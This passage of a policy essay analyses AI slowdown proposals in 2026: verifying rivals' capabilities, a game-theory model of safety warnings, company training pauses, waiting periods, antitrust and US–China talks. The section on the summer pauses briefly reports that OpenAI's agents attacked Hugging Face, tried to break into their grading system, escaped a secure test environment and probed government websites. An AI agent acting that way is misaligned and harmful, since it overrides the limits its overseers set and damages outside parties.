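| None of our models has reached level X | Tests of unreleased models | That the company is not yet at X |
| We have a model above level X and are holding it back | Tests of that model | That X can be reached |

The third claim would be the most useful for a lead rule. If every competitor had an evaluator certify that it was below the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic would have the clear evidence it needs. A competitor that refused would arouse suspicion, as Japan did in 1938. But the competitor might have an innocent reason to refuse, since a public certificate would also tell customers and investors that it was behind. A private certificate that only the leader could see would reduce that risk.

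METR is unusually well placed to tell a developer what a rival's AI can do, because it works with Anthropic and OpenAI and has carried out trial assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But it relies on the companies' goodwill for the access and free use of models that its research requires, and they may give it less access if they think its findings will reach their competitors.

Evaluators may be unable to reach a clear conclusion even with good access. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning models merely gave Anthropic the boost they had given OpenAI a year earlier.

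### Checking a rival state

An American company can let an outside evaluator such as METR test its models under a contract that protects its secrets. A government that wants to know what another country's developers can do has to rely on inspections, spies or the monitoring of AI chips.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Roughly how much compute a country has | Smuggled or home-made chips, and what the chips are doing |
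| Inspecting data centres | How the operators use the chips | Sites that the inspectors do not know about |
| Intelligence | Unreleased models and plans | Whatever the spies fail to find |

Chip tracking is the easiest method because it needs the least cooperation. Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, and exporters can record where they send their chips. But the less compute a frontier model needs, the less chip tracking shows about what a rival can do. If a rival needs only a fifth of 10^26 operations, about 6,400 H100s could train the model in three months, and they would fit in a building that looks much like any other data centre. backslashN reaches the same conclusion from Anthropic's figures, calling them bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

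Inspectors could check records of what a developer's chips are doing without seeing its models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that an ordinary audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. But a developer that hid 6% of a million H100s would still have 60,000 chips, almost twice as many as it needs for a secret run of 10^26 operations in three months. The auditors would also need permission from the rival's government. No treaty gives one country the right to inspect another's AI data centres, and a state that uses the same buildings for military work will have good reasons to refuse.

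Intelligence agencies can find out about unreleased models, which neither of the other methods does directly. But their evidence is hard to use in a public promise, because publishing it may expose the source. It can also arrive very late. In 1961 the American government learned only shortly before the announcement at the end of August that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, although Khrushchev had known since early July. An AI developer could reach a similar milestone without building a test site or moving equipment.

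Amodei's plan leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until its third and last step, on the condition that democracies take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Until democracies can verify it, a lead rule between states will rest on much weaker estimates than one between American companies would.

### When proof speeds up a rival

A developer that wants credit for withholding a capability has to show that it has one, which may encourage its rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

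Even an anonymous result can hint at which model produced it. METR identified some of Anthropic's models only by number in its published chart, but dprkay guessed from Model 4's date and high score that it belonged to the Mythos family.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. The laboratory can publish a warning, which helps others defend themselves, or say nothing. The warning describes only the danger, but because advanced laboratories find dangers more often, a rival who reads it has reason to think the laboratory is ahead. The rival then decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

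In Ding's numerical example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. It loses 3 either way, plus another 3 if the danger is real. Before any warning, the rival thinks the laboratory is 22% likely to be advanced and expects a net loss of 1.4 from speeding up. Suppose it then learns of a danger from a laboratory that had no choice about reporting it. Such laboratories are advanced 70% of the time, so the rival now expects a net gain of 1 and has reason to speed up, even though it knows the danger is real.

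When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories report less often because they have more to lose if the rival catches up. The rival allows for this. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that the remaining warnings would mostly come from laboratories not worth chasing. It therefore speeds up only some of the time. The table shows what happens when a laboratory's benefit from reporting is 4, when an outside reward raises it to 7, and when the laboratory can instead report to defenders in confidence:

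| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 | Benefit of 4, with a confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Larger rewards produce more warnings, but in this example they also make the rival speed up every time, and the extra racing does more harm than the warnings do good. The confidential option works much better, even though it reaches fewer defenders. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use it. The rival has to hold back, because if it sped up in response to public warnings more often, the other advanced laboratories that report would also choose the confidential option, and the remaining public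 warnings would not be worth responding to.

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when there is no outside reward for giving them, because a laboratory that gains only from preventing an accident will not publish a warning that makes one more likely. Publicity is an outside reward, so it weakens this reassurance. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic could have benefited from the announcement even if it sped up the race.

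Nobody has shown that it did. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access to hacking tools soon afterwards, but the programme had existed since February. There is better evidence that companies react to news of progress in mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The suggestion that the problem might be solvable was enough, even without a method. Similarly, the Soviets learned from the first American hydrogen bomb test that such a weapon could be built.

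Ding's results support using private certificates rather than public demonstrations. An evaluator can confirm to one competitor that Anthropic is keeping its promise without other companies learning which capability Anthropic is holding back. The competitor still learns something about that capability, unless the certificate covers only Anthropic's conduct, such as a waiting period or a limit on compute.

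The model also assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. Ding notes that if the laboratory's lead is too large to close, evidence of its progress discourages the rival instead. Some companies that have to wait under a lead rule may therefore be able to prove their lead safely. A company only a few months ahead has more reason to keep its progress secret, and a rival government may refuse to give up however far behind it is.

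## The AI slowdown proposals of late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help everyone slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down first. By the time Willison described it, it had 1,324 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

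Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the statement's wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics called the statement naive about China and asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that AI companies could stop themselves.

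Both companies stopped some work that summer, but only after accidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had also tried to break into the system that was grading them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

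### Nine hours in September

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next morning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

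His rivals replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

| Eastern time | Who | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Publishes the essay |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", but the details need work |

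The replies required no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would do. A company that hoped to race while the others waited would have sent one, just like a company that wanted everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a better test that night when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them.

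Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax two days after the essay appeared.

Later that month OpenAI halted training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months. It announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents had also escaped a secure test environment the weekend before, despite OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

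On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose commitments are voluntary. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. In December, the White House set deadlines under the accord for safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls, according to Reuters. None of those deadlines limits how fast a company may advance.

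By late 2026 nearly everyone favoured "pacing", but they had not agreed on what it meant. In October Altman told his staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. In November, Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers would turn to a flawed version of pacing unless its supporters worked out how to define and enforce it.

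### Two essays in one day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a federal law and a list of steps Anthropic was already taking. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. Amodei calls the 14-day wait "an experiment" in the essay, and Parekh reports that he describes all the steps that way, not as permanent commitments.

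Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes it as imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes its claim that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

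The table sorts the main steps by what each one depends on.

| Step | Who would take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training of the latest models | OpenAI | Until it is "confident that we have additional safeguards" |
| Delay pretraining | Anthropic | Until January, or longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Keep a new model out of capability research | Anthropic | For "the first 14 days after training" |
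| Pause general releases | Anthropic | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Limit the rate of progress | Companies in democracies | Coordination, some of it "legally challenging" |
| Wait 60 to 90 days, and stop at capability thresholds | All frontier companies in the US | An act of Congress |
| Limit superintelligence | All frontier developers | Agreement, and proof at each threshold that "sufficient safeguards are in place" |
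| Slow down worldwide | Democracies and authoritarian states | "To the extent this is possible", given how hard it is to verify |

The companies took the first four steps alone, and none of those steps formally depends on a rival. Anthropic's delay, for example, would not end if OpenAI made progress or grow longer if OpenAI paused. The other four steps depend on rivals, Congress or China, and nobody has started on them. So by early December the leading companies had practised some unconditional restraint, and had proposed a good deal of conditional restraint without starting on it.

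Rivals still matter in practice because Anthropic can end an experiment at any time. Amodei also wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

### What six weeks costs

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He reasons that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, and "a few months" means three, it would have used up this much of its lead:

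| Lead | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|
| 3 months, over an American rival | 46% |
| 6 months, over China | 23% |
| 12 months, over China | 12% |

But Anthropic stopped only pretraining. Its researchers could still look for better methods and improve existing models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That would be about 3% of a three-month lead. The commercial cost may be larger, since customers will get the next model later, but The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement.

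Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that such a trick would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. The evaluators whom Anthropic has let into its offices could probably tell whether the delay is real.

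No competitor appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December. In its essay, OpenAI referred to its September pause and proposed limits for everyone. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thinks safety troubles had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, the two companies have accidentally stayed roughly level.

Anthropic also did not say what response from a rival would lead it to go further. The psychologist Charles Osgood's plan for winding down the Cold War depended on inviting the other side to reciprocate, because without an invitation a rival can welcome a gesture without responding to it.

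### How a waiting period works

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better ones. It sets research back by less than 14 days, because the previous model carries on with the work in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets the work back by

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
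|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Waiting therefore does little harm when each model is only slightly better than the last, and does the most harm when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when delaying development would be most useful.

Lifland's group modelled the wait over the whole period in which AI takes over its own development. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume that the law would take effect in January 2027 and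 cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

That second assumption matters because Amodei's proposed legal wait would apply only to a model "with significantly greater capabilities". A company that made ten small improvements instead of one large one might never have to wait. Anthropic also lets its safety and security researchers use a new model during the 14 days, and their work overlaps with capability research. For example, using the model to make training runs more reliable for safety reasons also improves those runs.

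The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the proposed slowdown is far too small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he decided he should have said slowing to 85. Lifland wants a wait even longer than the 60 to 90 days, but he calls the 14 days "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps to them, and thinks it useful to practise the technique. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and says it may grow.

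RogerDearnaley offers a reason for not going much further alone. Suppose AI turns out well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it first and 60% of the time if anyone else does. The chance of a good outcome is then 60% if Anthropic drops out and 65% if it stays in with a one-in-four chance of being first. This calculation leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on everyone else's speed. If the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points whoever wins, the advantage of staying in disappears. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, but the argument depends on how much it does so, which nobody has measured.

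### A law for every American company

Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit and the pacing of the frontier. Under the last, if a model reached a capability threshold, the government could block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved correspondingly. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. An agency could substantially lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait.

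OpenAI's proposal also relies on thresholds and uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Constantin notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, but the same principles would become a real limit if someone outside the companies could refuse permission.

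Any threshold of this kind requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland thinks these judgements will be contested because so little is known about measuring the risks. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

A law with a large enough penalty removes American companies' temptation to race while a domestic rival holds back, as a fine would in a prisoner's dilemma. It also removes the fear of being the only one to hold back, since the rival faces the same penalty. The companies no longer need to watch each other, as long as they trust the regulator to do it.

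The law cannot bind Chinese developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as something done "within a given jurisdiction", and suggests that it may be good to start at home. But if all the American companies slow together, their order stays the same while their common lead over China shrinks. By Lifland's estimates, the legal waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about a sixth to a third of the lead that Amodei describes. It would delay the automation of white-collar work by somewhere between 29% of a 12-month lead and 83% of a six-month one. (Chinese developers might slow down too, if they depend on copying American models.)

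Congress had passed no such law by early December. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states be stricter. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

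When he signed the July statement, John Schulman wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. This is risky because antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to hold back products resembles a cartel's limits on output.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court rejected the argument and did not accept that competition could endanger the public.

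Even a public offer can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a company that printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had told investors that it would end a price war if the rival cooperated and resume it otherwise, which is a matching rule. The company settled. "We will delay for six weeks if OpenAI does" has the same form, although a court might well treat a safety delay differently from a price rise. The legal risk may be one reason Anthropic did not name a competitor in any of its steps on 30 November.

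Companies have options with less antitrust risk. Each can slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. They can lobby the government together, as their employees did in July. A law requiring a slowdown would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other, and it would remove the incentive to cheat. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support".

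*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows what companies might want to do with such permission. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause too. Everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. Developers therefore pause in response to a rival's bad result, with hardly any detection lag because the rival reports it. Amodei's September essay makes a similar proposal, urging every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, each paused after their own incidents.

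### The American and Chinese governments

American companies had a day of agreement in September, but Berkowitz found nothing similar in China. China's official statements favour international rules for AI without promising to slow down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports cooperation on safety but opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development or disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

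Xi Jinping visited the United States in the last full week of September 2026. He and Trump agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, according to Condon. The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was "leading China by a lot". In early November, Reuters reported, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This position also makes restraint conditional, but he has not specified how large a gap he would accept.

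Possible agreements differ greatly in how much trust they need:

| Agreement | What each side must trust | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous incidents | That the other reports honestly | Hotline announced |
| Use common measurements and reporting rules | That the results are comparable | OpenAI has proposed it |
| Slow development | That there is no hidden project | Neither government is known to have offered it |

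The middle row comes from OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September. It calls for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. It also names building an automated AI researcher as part of OpenAI's first goal, so OpenAI was asking for shared rules while pursuing the capability that most worried the signers of the July statement.

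A hotline is worth having even between rivals who will never agree to slow down, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. But a hotline does little to show either side how fast the other is advancing.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants to coordinate with China while tightening export controls on it. Mowshowitz lists the three bills he supports: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Their backers hope to attach them to the annual defence bill.

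The two policies complement each other in one respect, because anything that slows China gives American companies more time. Suppose American models would reach a critical level in 12 months at their present pace, and Chinese models would reach it nine months later. American companies could then take up to nine extra months without losing first place. If export controls slowed Chinese progress by a fifth, China would need about 26 months instead of 21, and American companies could take about 14 extra months.

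Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" would allow enough safety work to reduce the risk greatly. His own later figures put the lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so slowing down within the lead would yield a year at most, and only by giving up all of it. Export controls might make up the difference, but they would have to extend the lead considerably. Lifland's conclusion that a slowdown long enough to be safe requires a deal with China fits these numbers better than Amodei's plan does.

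Pressure makes a deal harder to get. Churchill offered Germany a naval holiday that would have kept the German fleet permanently smaller than Britain's, and Germany refused. Chinese leaders could reasonably see a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as a similar offer to stop the race while they are behind. They would have more reason to accept if the United States promised to relax the controls in return for verified limits. Controls that stay in place whatever China does help hold it back, but they give it no incentive to agree.

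Some measures could serve both purposes. The Chip Security Act is meant to make exported chips easier to locate, which would help catch smugglers now and might help verify an agreement later.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is conditional restraint on a national scale, but the trigger is very hard to judge because a stalling government looks much like one that is bargaining. Each month of talks would also shorten the US lead by up to a month. Limiting the pause to two months, for example, would limit the loss to between a sixth and a third of the lead.

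Sacks draws the opposite lesson from the short lead, arguing that slowing down only lets adversaries with no such qualms catch up. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That answer is persuasive for a six-week delay in pretraining, but much less so for a slowdown of a year or two.

### Who gains, and who checks

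The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) suspects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the plan mainly helps Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf argues that Anthropic favours rules requiring everyone to do what it already does, and would revise its proposals if they hindered it.

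Rules that Anthropic already follows would burden it less than its rivals. The speed limit, however, would most slow the company whose new models would speed up its research most, giving slower companies time to catch up. That may be why Musk and Altman agreed so quickly. Capability thresholds could hurt or help the leader. They would hold it back first, but they might also keep it in front for as long as they stood, because the government would stop everyone else from passing them.

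Anthropic also met part of Sacks's dare in November, when it slowed some of its work without waiting for a law. But a company interested only in favourable regulation might have done the same, since the steps seem to have required little sacrifice.

Karpf also objects that the industry would be policing itself. Bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by an AI company have neither advantage, and if they earn far less than the company's own staff, many will apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

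Amodei partly agrees with the premise, since his proposed law would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides in January whether its own security is good enough to start pretraining, and OpenAI decides when it has enough safeguards to train its latest models.
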